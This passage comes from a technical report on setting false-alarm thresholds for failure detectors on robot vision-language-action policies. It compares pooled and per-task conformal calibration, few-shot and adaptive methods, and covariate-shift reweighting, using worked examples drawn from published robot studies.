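The floors of 12.5% and 0.6% assume that every seen task can be used for calibration. In most experiments the seen tasks can't be, because the detector was trained on them. If it has learned to recognise them, even new successful rollouts on those tasks get lower scores than successful rollouts on an unseen task, so the unseen task is not exchangeable with the seen ones.

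VLA-TuG's results on LIBERO-X fit this explanation. Its calibration sets held only about one rollout per seen task, yet false alarms nearly doubled on unseen tasks, so too many rollouts from the same few tasks cannot have been the main cause. More likely causes are that the detector had trained on the calibration tasks and that 11 of the 14 runs deliberately held out unfamiliar combinations or skills.

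An engineer can remove the first cause by calibrating on whole tasks held out of the detector's training, but this raises the lowest possible target. If SAFE's seven seen LIBERO tasks were split into four for training and three for calibration, the lowest possible target would be 25%. On LIBERO-X, reserving 50 of the 175 tasks for calibration would allow targets down to 2%.

When tasks are scarce, the engineer can instead train one detector per task on all the other tasks, then use it to score the task left out. This takes little time because SAFE's detector trains in under a minute. Each peak then comes from a detector slightly different from the one in use, so the rank argument holds only approximately.

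### Whether users' tasks resemble benchmark tasks

The assumption that old and new tasks come from one population is hard to defend for robot benchmarks, because researchers choose benchmark tasks partly for their usefulness in experiments. The SAFE team dropped a task at which the policy nearly always succeeded, and it ran each Franka task until it had 30 successes and 30 failures, which is impractical for very easy or very hard tasks. A factory or household would choose tasks for other reasons and would probably prefer those at which the robot rarely fails.

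The number of tasks can also overstate how varied a benchmark is. LIBERO-X has 218 tasks but only eight skills. Counting tasks may be reasonable if a user asks for another task with a known skill, but if the user asks for a new skill, the relevant count is the number of skills. With seven skills for calibration, the lowest target is again 12.5%, however many tasks each skill has.

An engineer with a log of what users ask the robot to do can make the assumption true by drawing 19 different requests from it at random. The engineer then records successes on each request and picks one success from each at random. The largest of the 19 peaks is a valid 5% threshold for the next request from the same users, on average over requests, provided the detector was not trained on any of these requests. Nineteen successes on a single task would give a 5% threshold for that task only. Requests at which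 the robot never succeeds have no peaks to include, but they cannot produce false alarms either.

### What robot researchers do

Like *SAFE*, *FailureSpot* pools successful rollouts from the seen tasks. A detector for a new task with no rollouts has few alternatives to this kind of pooling.

Per-task thresholds are common when researchers have successful rollouts from every task. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) sets a constant threshold for each task at the 90th percentile of its calibration peaks. As described, this is the quantile without a finite-sample correction. With 20 calibration rollouts, it would be the 18th smallest peak, and the expected false-alarm rate would be 3 in 21, or 14%. The paper also computes its detection measures separately for each task, so readers can see if detection is poor on any one of them.

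*VLA-FAIL* sets its constant thresholds separately for each task and policy in its six real-world tasks, from 20 successful rollouts. On the simulated LIBERO-Plus benchmark, it uses 100 calibration rollouts for each of four suites, so all the tasks in a suite share a threshold.

The detector raises an alarm when either of two scores crosses its own 5% threshold. If each threshold is the largest of 20 peaks, the expected false-alarm rate is at most 2 in 21, or 9.5%. The measured rates in the real-world tests were:

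| Task | X-VLA policy | π0.5 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 0% | 14% |
| Drawer | 7% | 33% |
| Cups | 8% | 8% |
| Kitchen | 14% | 12% |
| Stack T | 0% | 0% |
| Mixer | 17% | 0% |

The results for the two policies on the cups task are identical for every detector and measure, which is probably a copying error. If they are counted once, the average is 9.5%, the same as the limit. The rates for single tasks range from 0% to 33%, which shows how much a threshold set from 20 successes can vary. Small test sets add to the spread. X-VLA succeeded at about 22 of 104 attempts to stack the T-shaped blocks, and 20 of those went into calibration, so its 0% was measured on about two rollouts.

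The 33% false-alarm rate for π0.5 on the drawer task comes from about 67 successes, so a small test set does not explain it. One of the two scores gave 25% on its own. If the threshold is the largest of 20 exchangeable peaks, a rate that high has a probability below 1%, but this is the worst of 22 thresholds, so chance could still explain it.

The paper doesn't list false-alarm rates for LIBERO-Plus, but they can be calculated from its balanced accuracy and the share of failures caught. They range from 6% to 14% across the eight combinations of suite and policy, and again average 9.5%. The range is narrower because the calibration and test sets are larger. These rates don't show how individual tasks vary. Each is an average over a whole suite, so one task could have a rate of 50% without changing the average much.

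*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives the cleanest test of a per-task threshold. Its detector, FoMo-FD, learns from successful demonstrations how the camera view should change after the robot's commanded motions, and its score rises when the observed change is unlikely. The paper tests the detector on two simulated tasks, picking up a needle and placing a ring over a post, and on two tasks with a real surgical robot, retracting tissue and inserting a shunt. Each task had its own policy, so the paper does not test a generalist VLA policy.

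For each task, the team set the threshold to the highest peak detector score among 19 successful rollouts, which gives a target false-alarm rate of 5%, and tested it on 20 other successes. With the wrist camera, the detector raised false alarms on 2 of 80 successes (2.5%) and caught 95.6% of 320 failures. With a fixed camera, it raised no false alarms but caught only 46.2% of failures. Averaged over four training runs of the detector, the false-alarm rates were below the target, at 4.7% with the wrist camera and 3.1% with the fixed one.

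Both wrist-camera false alarms occurred on the ring task, a rate of 2 in 20 successes, or 10%. With so few successes, a 95% confidence interval for that task runs from about 3% to 30%. The results support the method on average over four tasks but are too few to confirm it for each one. The study also includes no new tasks, since each threshold was set using successes from the same task and policy it was applied to.

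### The case for pooling and the case for splitting

There appears to be no published comparison of pooled and per-task thresholds for failure alarms on the same VLA rollouts. Park and colleagues compared three kinds of threshold on LIBERO-10: a fixed value of 0.5, a calibrated constant and a time-varying band. The choice made little difference with OpenVLA, but the time-varying band did noticeably better with π0. Their comparison covers how a threshold should vary over time and doesn't address which tasks should share one. *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* compares global and per-task calibration, but for declining actions rather than raising failure alarms.

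The main argument for pooling is that it requires less data from each task. Ten tasks with 10 successes each give a pool of 100, enough for a finite threshold at a 1% target, whereas 10 successes from one task are too few even at 5%. A pooled threshold can also be used on a new task immediately. Without one, the robot would have no alarm during its first attempts, when the policy is least reliable.

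The main argument for separate thresholds is that a pooled false-alarm rate can look fine while the detector is unusable on one task. In the example, a worker who runs only the cloth task gets a 19% false-alarm rate, even though the rate on drawers is 0.9%. Frequent false alarms may lead that worker to ignore or switch off the detector on the task where the policy is probably weakest. The drawer task has the opposite problem of missed failures, which are harder to notice because they don't appear in the alarm log.

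For seen tasks with enough successes, the per-task threshold is better, since data from other tasks can only make it less accurate. Unseen tasks need a pooled threshold, which will be imperfect. Weighting tasks equally is better than weighting them by successes, because otherwise the tasks at which the policy does best dominate. How high to set the threshold should depend on which error is worse. If a missed failure could break something, the pooled threshold on the mug task may be preferable despite its 55% false alarms, because the higher threshold reduces them to 39% but catches fewer failures.

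SAFE's recorded Franka rollouts, with 30 successes per task, would allow a direct comparison of pooled and per-task thresholds. A detector trained on six of the tasks could be calibrated on 19 successes from each of the other seven, once with a pooled threshold and once with seven separate ones. Both versions could then be tested on the remaining 77 successes from those seven tasks.

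## Resetting the threshold from a few rollouts of the new task

Setting a threshold for a new task requires successful rollouts of that task, and the direct way to get them is to have the robot attempt it. The rank rule then limits false alarms on the new task, however different the scores were on the old tasks.

### The procedure

1. Fix the policy version, the cameras and the controller that the robot will use. Any later fine-tuning changes the scores and makes the recorded peaks useless.
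2. Draw the starting conditions of each attempt at random from those expected in use: object positions, clutter, lighting and wording. Nineteen successes from one mug position on one afternoon give a threshold for that position and that afternoon. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* warns that robot data recorded in sequence tend to be correlated, so it helps to spread the attempts over several days.
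3. Decide how many successes to collect and run until they are complete. Stopping at the 19th success does no harm, but adding more until the threshold looks convenient does.
4. Log the detector's score without letting alarms stop the robot, and have a person step in only to prevent damage. If the old alarm stops rollouts, every recorded success peaks below the old threshold, so the new one can never be higher.
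5. Sort the peak scores and apply the rank rule.
6. Keep the detector's weights as they are, since calibration successes must stay out of its training.

An engineer can reset a time-varying threshold such as that of *SAFE* by keeping the mean curve and spread from the seen tasks and recomputing only the width. The rank argument holds for any curve fixed beforehand, so 19 successes are enough for a 5% target. Resetting the curve as well would seem to need twice as many, because half of them would set the curve and half the width. The old curve must reach the new task's time limit, and if it fits the task badly, the band will be wide and miss more failures.

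### What a given number of successes buys

With the largest of $n$ peaks as the threshold, the average false-alarm rate is $1/(n+1)$, the lowest target that $n$ successes can support. By the beta law, the realised rate exceeds $r$ with probability $(1-r)^n$. To be 95% sure of a rate of at most 10%, the engineer needs

$$0.9^n \le 0.05, \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.9} = 28.4,$$

so 29 successes, compared with 59 for a rate of at most 5%.

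| Successes | Lowest possible target | Chance that the true rate exceeds 10% | Rate that the threshold stays under with 95% confidence | Average attempts at 36% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 59% | 45% | 14 |
| 10 | 9% | 35% | 26% | 28 |
| 19 | 5% | 14% | 15% | 52 |
| 29 | 3.3% | 4.7% | 9.8% | 80 |
| 59 | 1.7% | 0.2% | 5.0% | 162 |

The largest peak also rises as successes accumulate, and a higher threshold misses more failures. If failures again peak 3 standard deviations above successes, the typical threshold catches 97% of failures with 5 successes, 88% with 19 and 77% with 59. An engineer who wants no more than 10% false alarms should therefore use extra successes to set the threshold at a lower-ranked peak. The second largest of 46 peaks and the third largest of 61 give the same 95% confidence as the largest of 29, and they catch about 89% and 90% of failures instead of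 85%.

To reduce the influence of any single rollout, the bimanual study draws 32 random halves of its held-out successes, sets a threshold on each half and averages the thresholds. With 20 successes, this would average the largest peak from each set of ten. That average varies less than the largest peak of all 20 but is also lower. The rank proof doesn't cover an averaged threshold, so the engineer would lose the guarantee.

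### The cost in robot attempts

Only successes count towards the threshold, so setting it takes more rollouts when the policy often fails. In the real-robot data of *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, the VLA-TuG paper, the policy succeeded in 145 of 399 rollouts, or 36%. At that rate, getting 19 successes takes 52 attempts on average, and about 70 to be 95% sure of getting them. If each attempt takes two minutes including resetting the scene, 52 attempts take an hour and three quarters. A policy that succeeds 85% of the time would need 22 attempts on average.

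The VLA-TuG team's 49 or 50 rollouts per task yielded 18 successes on average, one fewer than a 5% threshold requires. The team had trained its policy on 50 to 100 demonstrations of each of the eight tasks, so a task without demonstrations could easily need more rollouts.

The team pooled seven real tasks instead of setting a threshold for each, and set aside 10% of their rollouts for calibration, which left 12 to 14 successes. With so few, a finite conformal threshold exists only for false-alarm targets of about 7% and above, which rules out 5%. Learn-then-Test needs far more successes. At the strictness the team chose, 14 successes with no alarms can certify only that the false-alarm rate is at most 35%, and the procedure must also certify a minimum share of failures caught. The team concluded that it could certify both targets in fewer than half of the real-robot runs, and tested its guarantees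 only in simulation.

In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) had even less calibration data, only five runs for each starting task. They replayed recorded runs of four VLA policies on SO-101 arms. They set a target false-alarm rate of 50%, for which one successful run is enough to set a threshold, and did not report the false-alarm rate on real robots.

With about 20 successes per task, *VLA-FAIL* and the surgical-robot detector FoMo-FD kept their average false-alarm rates at or below the expected level, but both set a separate threshold for each task from the start. No published test seems to have measured the false-alarm rate on a real robot after resetting the threshold of a detector trained on many tasks from a few successes of an unseen one.

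### Borrowing strength from the old tasks

When 19 successful rollouts of the new task are too many to collect, rollouts from the old tasks can supply some of the missing data, but only under some assumption about how the new task resembles the old ones.

The simplest method pools both and gives the new rollouts more weight. Each of the $n$ new peaks gets weight 1 and each of the $m$ old peaks a smaller weight $w$, chosen in advance. The threshold is the smallest value $t$ for which

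$$\text{total weight of the peaks up to } t \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)(n + wm + 1),$$

where the extra 1 stands for the next rollout. The bound of Barber and colleagues, applied to independent rollouts, limits the excess over the target to

$$\frac{wm\,(2d-d^2)}{n+wm+1},$$

where $d$ is the total variation distance between old and new successful peaks. The method therefore assumes that old and new successes score similarly, and a smaller $w$ makes it depend less on this.

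Five new successes are too few for a 10% false-alarm target. Adding 100 old ones at weight 0.04 brings the total weight to the required 9, and the threshold becomes the largest of all 105 peaks. If the new task's successes score one standard deviation higher than the old ones, the bound allows a false-alarm rate of up to 35%. But the threshold is at least as high as the largest of the five new peaks, so the average rate cannot exceed 1 in 6. In this case the old rollouts can only raise the threshold, so the detector raises fewer false alarms but misses more failures, especially if the old tasks scored much higher than the new one.

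Recentring uses the old tasks differently. It assumes that tasks differ in the level of their scores but that successes scatter around that level in the same way. The engineer computes the mean peak $\bar M$ of the first few successes on the new task and adds a margin $q$ learned from the old tasks:

$$\text{threshold} = \bar M_{\text{new}} + q.$$

To find the margin $q$, the engineer takes the same number of successes from each old task, computes their mean score, and records how far the scores of that task's other successes lie above the mean. The margin is a high quantile of these differences.

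In the mug task from the previous section, successful peaks average 2.5 with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the first five successes peak at 1.6, 2.1, 2.4, 2.9 and 3.5, which also average 2.5. The difference between a new peak and the mean of five others has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1 + 1/5} = 1.095$, so with many old tasks the margin for a 10% target is $1.28 \times 1.095 = 1.40$.

| Threshold for the mug task | Value | False alarms | Failures caught |
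|---|---|---|---|
| Old pooled threshold | 2.37 | 55% | 99.9% |
| Largest of the five new peaks | 3.5 | 16% | 98% |
| Mean of the five plus 1.40 | 3.90 | 8% | 95% |

The five peaks happened to average 2.5. If their mean had been one standard error lower, at 2.05, the recentred threshold would have given 17% false alarms. The false-alarm rate is 10% only on average over possible sets of five rollouts. If the peaks of successful rollouts spread twice as widely on the new task as on the old ones, that average rises to 26%.

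Also dividing by the standard deviation of the first successes removes the assumption of equal spread, so the distributions only need to have the same shape. But five peaks give a poor estimate of a standard deviation, so the margin has to grow to about 1.68 estimated standard deviations, and the average share of failures caught falls from 93% to 88%.

### Few-shot conformal prediction

Both versions of recentring need a correction when there are few old tasks, and Fisch, Schuster and colleagues (2021), in *Few-shot Conformal Prediction with Auxiliary Tasks*, supply it. Their method starts with any rule that turns a few scores from a task into a guess at its threshold. It applies the rule to each of $K$ old tasks, giving a guess $\hat Q_i$ for task $i$, and finds the smallest correction $\lambda$ that satisfies

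$$\frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{i=1}^{K} F_i(\hat Q_i + \lambda) \ge 1-\alpha,$$

where $F_i(x)$ is the share of task $i$'s successes with peaks up to $x$. The threshold for the new task is its own guess plus $\lambda$. If the $K$ old tasks and the new one are exchangeable, the false-alarm rate is at most $\alpha$ on average over tasks. The mean of five peaks is a valid guess, and $\lambda$ then takes the place of the margin $q$.

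The number of old tasks limits the target just as it did when each task supplied one success, so a 10% target needs at least nine old tasks. The correction is severe just above this minimum. With 13 tasks, the average $F_i$ must reach 96.9%, so only 3.1% of old successes may cross the threshold. In the mug example, this raises the margin from 1.40 to 2.05 and lowers the share of failures caught from 93% to 81%. With 50 tasks, the share caught is 91%.

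Fisch and colleagues classified images, classified relations between entities in sentences, and predicted chemical properties of molecules, using 16 examples per class or property. Sixteen examples are too few for a 5% error target, because the lowest target they can support is $1/17$, or 5.9%. Ordinary conformal prediction therefore returned all ten candidate labels in both classification problems and an infinite interval for the molecules, which is equivalent to a failure detector that never raises an alarm. Using data from other tasks reduced the average set to 3.8 labels for images and 1.7 for relations, and the sets still contained the right label 95% of the time.

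The chemistry experiment used 296 tasks, far more than most robot laboratories have. The tasks used for the correction must again be ones the detector did not train on. A guarantee that holds on average over tasks is also weaker than the rank rule's guarantee for this task, so the engineer should replace the borrowed threshold once enough successful rollouts are available.

### Updating the threshold during use

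Recording can also continue after the robot goes into service. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the level at which they read the threshold from the calibration scores. After each outcome,

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the working level and $\gamma$ a small step size. For a failure detector, $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if a successful rollout raised an alarm and 0 if it did not. A false alarm lowers the level by $\gamma(1-\alpha)$, which raises the threshold. A quiet success raises the level by $\gamma\alpha$. The two balance when false alarms occur at rate $\alpha$.

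This method needs no assumption about how the new task resembles the old ones, but the guarantee applies only over long periods. After $T$ successes, the overall false-alarm rate differs from the target by at most

$$\frac{\max(\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{T\gamma}.$$

With the paper's step size of 0.005 and a 10% target, the bound is $181/T$, so it is uninformative for the first 181 successes and falls to 5 percentage points only after 3,620.

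Actual progress is faster than the bound implies, but still slow. Suppose the peak scores of successful rollouts are one standard deviation higher on the new task, so the old 10% threshold gives 39% false alarms. To bring false alarms back to 10%, the level has to fall from 10% to 1.1%. Ignoring chance fluctuations, the false-alarm rate is still 26% after about 45 successes and 15% after about 110. Resetting the threshold from 19 successes is much quicker.

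A step size of 0.05 moves the level ten times as fast, but each false alarm then lowers it by 0.045, so a single one takes it from 0.011 to below zero, where the threshold is infinite. The robot then has no working alarm until seven more successes have raised the level again. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) develops a version that adapts as the size of the shift changes and does not need to know that size beforehand.

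Jadhav and colleagues apply the same idea directly to the threshold, raising it after each false alarm and lowering it slightly after each success without an alarm. In simulation, they changed the lighting, the objects, the camera or the robot's wear without giving the detector any information about the change. With a 10% target, their overall false-alarm rates were 8.2 to 8.9% across benchmarks, compared with 8.2 to 23.2% for SAFE's fixed band. When lighting and objects changed together, their method's rate was 19 to 37%. The policy failed in 45 to 78% of those rollouts, which left fewer successes from which to correct the threshold.

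Their results also show why failed rollouts must not move the threshold. When they updated it after every rollout, the false-alarm rate fell to 0.5%, but the detector flagged only 29% of failures instead of 94%, because each correct alarm counted as an error and pushed the threshold up. Updating only on successes requires knowing the outcome of every rollout, which is unavailable if the alarm stops the robot. An operator can let some flagged rollouts continue under supervision, but only where a failure would do little harm.

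*ARMADA* (2025) lets people take over from several robots when a detector signals that help is needed. According to Jadhav and colleagues, the system adjusts the detector's threshold after both false alarms and missed failures. The detector averaged nearly 95% accuracy over four real tasks, but accuracy combines both kinds of error, so this figure doesn't show what false-alarm rate the adjustment achieved.

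### When the scores no longer rank failures

Resetting the threshold leaves the order of the scores unchanged. If failures on the new task no longer score above successes, a new threshold gives the requested false-alarm rate but still misses most failures.

In the real-robot recordings of Jadhav and colleagues, this happened when they switched to a different task or policy version. Their fixed detector's within-task ROC-AUC, averaged over the four policies, fell from 62% on the original task to 53.6% after the switch. If the scores of successes and failures are normally distributed with equal spread, a detector with a ROC-AUC of 53.6% catches about 12% of failures at a 10% false-alarm rate, while a random alarm would catch 10%.

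The remedy is to retrain part of the detector on outcomes from the new task. Jadhav and colleagues keep the network's hidden layers and refit only its last, linear layer after each rollout. The new weights $\theta$ minimise

$$\sum_k \rho^{\,e-k}\,\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{c}(y_k - \theta^\top z_c)^2 + a\|\theta-\bar\theta\|^2,$$

plus a small stabilising term. Here $e$ is the latest rollout, $y_k$ is 1 if rollout $k$ failed and 0 if it succeeded, and $z_c$ is the network's encoding of plan $c$ in that rollout, which has $n_k$ plans. The factor $\rho$, slightly below 1, gradually discounts old rollouts. The last term pulls the weights towards their original values $\bar\theta$, so the detector changes little until outcomes accumulate.

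After the switch, refitting raised the ROC-AUC to 65.6%. It made no difference in the first ten runs, where both detectors scored 53%, but in runs 21 to 30 the refitted detector reached 71% and the fixed one 51%. By the same normal-distribution calculation, an ROC-AUC of 71% corresponds to catching about 31% of failures at a 10% false-alarm rate. This is a clear improvement, but the detector would still miss most failures.

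The original detector was trained on only ten real runs, so a stronger one might lose less or recover more. Refitting also lowered the score on the original task, from 62% with the fixed detector to 56% with the refitted one, which is a reason to keep the weights if the ranking still holds.

*FARM* (2026) adapts a larger part of its detector, a readout with 33,985 parameters. The readout sits on top of a frozen world model, a network that predicts how a scene will develop. Training starts from the readout values learned on the old tasks and continues on successful and failed rollouts from the new setting.

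An engineer who has collected 19 successes in 52 attempts also has 33 failures, which can show whether retraining is necessary. Because the failures aren't used to set the threshold, the share of them that crosses it is a fair estimate of the share of failures the detector will catch. The ROC-AUC needs the same correction for rollout length as in SAFE's tests. With 19 successes and 33 failures, its standard error near 50% is about 8 points, so an ROC-AUC of 85% is clearly better than guessing, but 60% could be chance.

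If the ranking has failed, the same 52 rollouts can be used to retrain the detector, but not also to set its threshold. Collecting 19 new successes for that would take another 52 attempts at the same success rate.

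## Reweighting old rollouts to match a new scene

Collecting 19 new successes can take 50 attempts or more. Sometimes the old rollouts already cover the scenes the robot will meet, but in the wrong proportions. A robot that moves from a tidy laboratory to a crowded workshop may see the same kinds of scene, but cluttered ones much more often. This is covariate shift, as in the earlier laundry example. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) showed how to correct a conformal threshold for it by weighting the old data.

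### The weighted threshold

The weight of a situation $x$ is its likelihood ratio:

$$w(x) = \frac{\text{share of } x \text{ among successes at the new site}}{\text{share of } x \text{ among successes at the old site}}.$$

The threshold then comes from the following steps:

1. For each of the $n$ old successes, record the situation $x_i$, the peak score and the weight $w(x_i)$.
2. Before a new rollout starts, record its situation $x$ and look up $w(x)$.
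3. Divide every weight by the total, so that the shares add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_j w(x_j) + w(x)}, \qquad p_{\text{new}} = \frac{w(x)}{\sum_j w(x_j) + w(x)}.$$

4. Place the new rollout's share, $p_{\text{new}}$, at infinity, because nobody knows its peak yet.
5. Sort the old peaks and add up their shares from the lowest. The threshold is the peak at which the sum reaches $1-\alpha$. If all the old shares together fall short of that, the threshold is infinite.

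With equal weights, every share is $1/(n+1)$ and these steps reproduce the ordinary rank rule.

The proof resembles the earlier one. Suppose we know all $n+1$ pairs of situation and peak, but not which pair belongs to the new rollout. If the rollouts are exchangeable, every pair is equally likely to be the new one. Under covariate shift, each pair's probability is its share, which is larger for situations common at the new site. The new peak therefore exceeds the threshold with probability at most $\alpha$.

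Rounding in the ordinary rank rule raises coverage above the target by less than $1/(n+1)$. Tibshirani and colleagues point out that no such limit holds in general with weights, because a single old rollout can carry a large share of the total weight and push the threshold far higher than the target requires.

### Twenty successes and a cluttered workshop

Suppose 15 of 20 old successes came from plain scenes and 5 from cluttered ones, while successes at the new site are 30% plain and 70% cluttered. Each old plain success gets weight $0.30/0.75 = 0.4$ and each cluttered one $0.70/0.25 = 2.8$, so the weights sum to $15 \times 0.4 + 5 \times 2.8 = 20$.

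A common measure of how much data the weights leave is the effective sample size:

$$\hat n = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{20^2}{15 \times 0.16 + 5 \times 7.84} = 9.6.$$

After reweighting, the 20 rollouts have an effective sample size of about 9.6, because five of them have most of the weight. The formula is a heuristic, but it worked well in experiments by Tibshirani and colleagues, where weighted intervals varied between calibration sets about as much as unweighted intervals calibrated on $\hat n$ points.

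An ordinary 10% threshold needs nine successes, and 9.6 is enough in a plain scene but not in a cluttered one. In the plain scene, the new rollout's own share of the total weight is $0.4/20.4$, or 2%, so the threshold is finite. In the cluttered scene, its share is $2.8/22.8$, or 12.3%. The old rollouts then hold only 87.7% of the weight, short of the 90% needed for a finite threshold, so no alarm can sound. The detector meets its false-alarm target at this site by never raising an alarm in most of the scenes.

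With 28 old successes in the same proportions, the share in a cluttered scene falls to 9.1%, which is low enough for a finite threshold. A 5% target needs 56 successes, and robot calibration sets are often smaller than that.

With unlimited rollouts the method does what it promises. Suppose successful peaks average 0 in plain scenes and 1.5 in cluttered ones, with standard deviation 1, and failures again peak 3 higher. For a 10% target:

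| | Old threshold | Reweighted threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 1.96 | 2.58 |
| False alarms at the new site | 23% | 10% |
| False alarms in plain scenes | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| False alarms in cluttered scenes | 32% | 14% |
| Failures caught in plain scenes | 85% | 66% |
| Failures caught in cluttered scenes | 99% | 97% |

The 10% is an average over the new mix, and cluttered scenes still exceed it. With only two kinds of scene, an engineer who can collect nine cluttered successes would do better to set a separate threshold for each kind, which doesn't require knowing the mix. Weighting is more useful when situations vary continuously, for example in the distance between objects.

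As in the unweighted case, the guarantee is an average over calibration sets. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives a stricter version that holds for a single calibration set with a stated confidence. One of its examples has a weight of 21 on a rare situation and about 0.99 everywhere else. A bound based on the largest weight would treat the calibration set as 21 times smaller, although by the formula above the effective sample shrinks by only about a sixth. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (Lou and Luo, 2026) instead computes a probability distribution for the realised error rate at every possible threshold, which shows how uncertain that rate is.

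### What belongs in the situation

For a whole rollout, the situation consists of the first camera image, the instruction and the robot's starting state, all of which exist before the policy acts. Later images show the results of its actions, so they are part of the outcome. For example, an image of the gripper hovering beside a cup partly reflects how the rollout is going, so weighting by it would mix the policy's behaviour with the properties of the site.

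*VLA-Scope* (2026) also uses the first observation and the instruction, but to predict a category of shift, which it passes to its failure detector as an input.

The situation must also capture everything that differs between the sites and affects the scores. If the workshop's cups look the same as the laboratory's but are heavier, successful rollouts may score differently even though the first image is identical. Weights based on the image cannot correct for this. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) cites the argument that pure covariate shift is no more plausible in practice than other shifts, especially when unobserved factors are present.

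### Weights without knowing which rollouts succeeded

The threshold concerns successes, so the weights should compare successes at the two sites. The engineer doesn't know which new rollouts will succeed. *Improving the Sensitivity of Gravitational Wave Detection with Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2026), which sets a separate threshold for each label, describes the same difficulty with unlabelled data. Bayes' rule gives

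$$\frac{P_{\text{new}}(x \mid \text{success})}{P_{\text{old}}(x \mid \text{success})} = \frac{P_{\text{new}}(x)}{P_{\text{old}}(x)} \cdot \frac{P_{\text{new}}(\text{success} \mid x)}{P_{\text{old}}(\text{success} \mid x)} \cdot \frac{P_{\text{old}}(\text{success})}{P_{\text{new}}(\text{success})}.$$

If the policy succeeds equally often in the same situation at both sites, the middle factor is 1. The last factor doesn't depend on $x$, so step 3 cancels it. The ratio for all rollouts therefore gives the same threshold as the ratio for successes.

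Suppose the 20 old successes came from 20 attempts in plain scenes, where the policy succeeds 75% of the time, and 10 in cluttered ones, where it succeeds 50% of the time. To produce the 30/70 mix of successes, two ninths of attempts at the new site must be in plain scenes and seven ninths in cluttered ones. Across all attempts, the ratios of new to old frequency are then 0.33 for plain scenes and 2.33 for cluttered ones. Both are five sixths of the weights for successes, 0.4 and 2.8, so each rollout's share of the total weight is the same either way. The alarm calibrated on 20 rollouts cannot sound in cluttered scenes, where seven out of eight failures at the new site happen.

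If the success rate in cluttered scenes is 25% at the new site instead of 50%, the true weights for successes are 0.62 for plain scenes and 2.15 for cluttered ones. A successful cluttered rollout should therefore count 3.5 times as much as a plain one, but weights based on all attempts make it count 7 times as much. Such a drop also suggests that successful rollouts may score differently at the new site, which no reweighting can correct.

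### Estimating the ratio with a classifier

Sometimes the mix of conditions at the new site is known. Tibshirani and colleagues describe a hospital that shares only the fraction of its patients who have some private trait. That fraction is enough to compute weights if patients who match on the trait are alike at both hospitals. A workshop manager who reports that 70% of successful jobs involve clutter provides the same kind of information.

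Otherwise, the engineer can train a classifier to distinguish old first images from new ones. If $\hat p(x)$ is its estimated probability that an image is new, the weight is

$$\hat w(x) = \frac{\hat p(x)}{1-\hat p(x)}.$$

Suppose the classifier compares the 30 old attempts with 27 first images from the new site, 6 plain and 21 cluttered. A plain image is new with probability 6/26, so its weight is 6/20 = 0.3. A cluttered image is new with probability 21/31, so its weight is 21/10 = 2.1, again 7 times the plain weight. The new images need no outcomes, so someone can photograph the scenes before the robot attempts the task. The classifier's training images should come from rollouts outside the calibration set.

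Tibshirani and colleagues tested reweighting on 1,503 noise measurements from aircraft wings, a dataset with only five input variables. They used an artificial shift and a target miss rate of 10%. Unweighted intervals missed 17.8% of new values, and intervals with the exact weights missed 9.2%. With weights estimated by logistic regression or random forests, the miss rate was 9.0%.

A camera image has many thousands of variables. A flexible classifier could separate the two sites perfectly by wall colour, giving old images weights near zero and new ones enormous weights. If it assigns a probability of 0.01 to every old image and 0.99 to every new one, the new rollout's share of the total weight is over 99% and the alarm never sounds. Even with five variables, the random forests sometimes returned a probability of exactly 1, which gives an infinite weight, so Tibshirani and colleagues limited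 the estimates to between 0.01 and 0.99.

One remedy is to describe each scene by a few features, such as the number of objects and the distance between them. Reweighting on these features is valid if the sites differ only in how often the features take each value. The description can omit wall colour only if the detector's score doesn't respond to it, and the score may well respond if the detector reads the policy's activations.

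Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, limit the damage from a wrong ratio. The estimated weights imply some distribution of situations, $\hat Q$, which may differ from the true one at the new site, $Q$. The average false-alarm rate is then at most

$$\alpha + d_{TV}(Q, \hat Q).$$

If the weights imply that 60% of new successes are in cluttered scenes but the true share is 70%, the distance is 10 percentage points, so the bound for a 10% target is 20%. In the example with unlimited rollouts, the actual rate would be 11.6%.

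Capping large weights makes a finite threshold easier to reach but introduces the same kind of error. In the 20-rollout example, a cap of 1.4 reduces a new cluttered-scene rollout's share of the total weight to 9.7%, and the threshold becomes the largest of the 20 peaks. But the weights now imply that 54% of new successes are in cluttered scenes instead of 70%, so the bound rises to 26%.

### Situations with no old rollouts

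Reweighting requires overlap, meaning every situation at the new site must have had some chance of occurring at the old one. *KMM-CP* (2026) states this condition for its own method, which uses kernel mean matching to choose weights that make the old data resemble the new data on average, without training a classifier.

A new task, such as folding a towel for the first time, usually violates the condition, but a classifier will still return a number for the towel scene. If it clearly separates the scene from the old ones, the threshold is infinite, which at least reveals the problem. If it mistakes the towel for a cloth from an old task, the threshold is finite and may be badly wrong.

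Describing tasks by general features, such as skill, object size and time limit, can make old and new tasks overlap in those features even if the tasks themselves differ. The weights then depend on the assumption that tasks with the same features produce the same scores.

Weights based on starting scenes cannot correct for a changed policy either, but Mittal and Gupta show that other weights can correct for some policy changes when predicting a single step. The weight for a step is how often the robot reaches its current state under the new policy relative to the old one, multiplied by how likely the new policy is to choose the action relative to the old one. Over a whole rollout, the action ratios multiply. If the new policy is 10% more likely to choose each of 80 recorded action chunks, the weight is $1.1^{80}$, about 2,000. If it is 10% less likely, the weight is about 0.0002, so a few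 old rollouts would hold almost all the weight.

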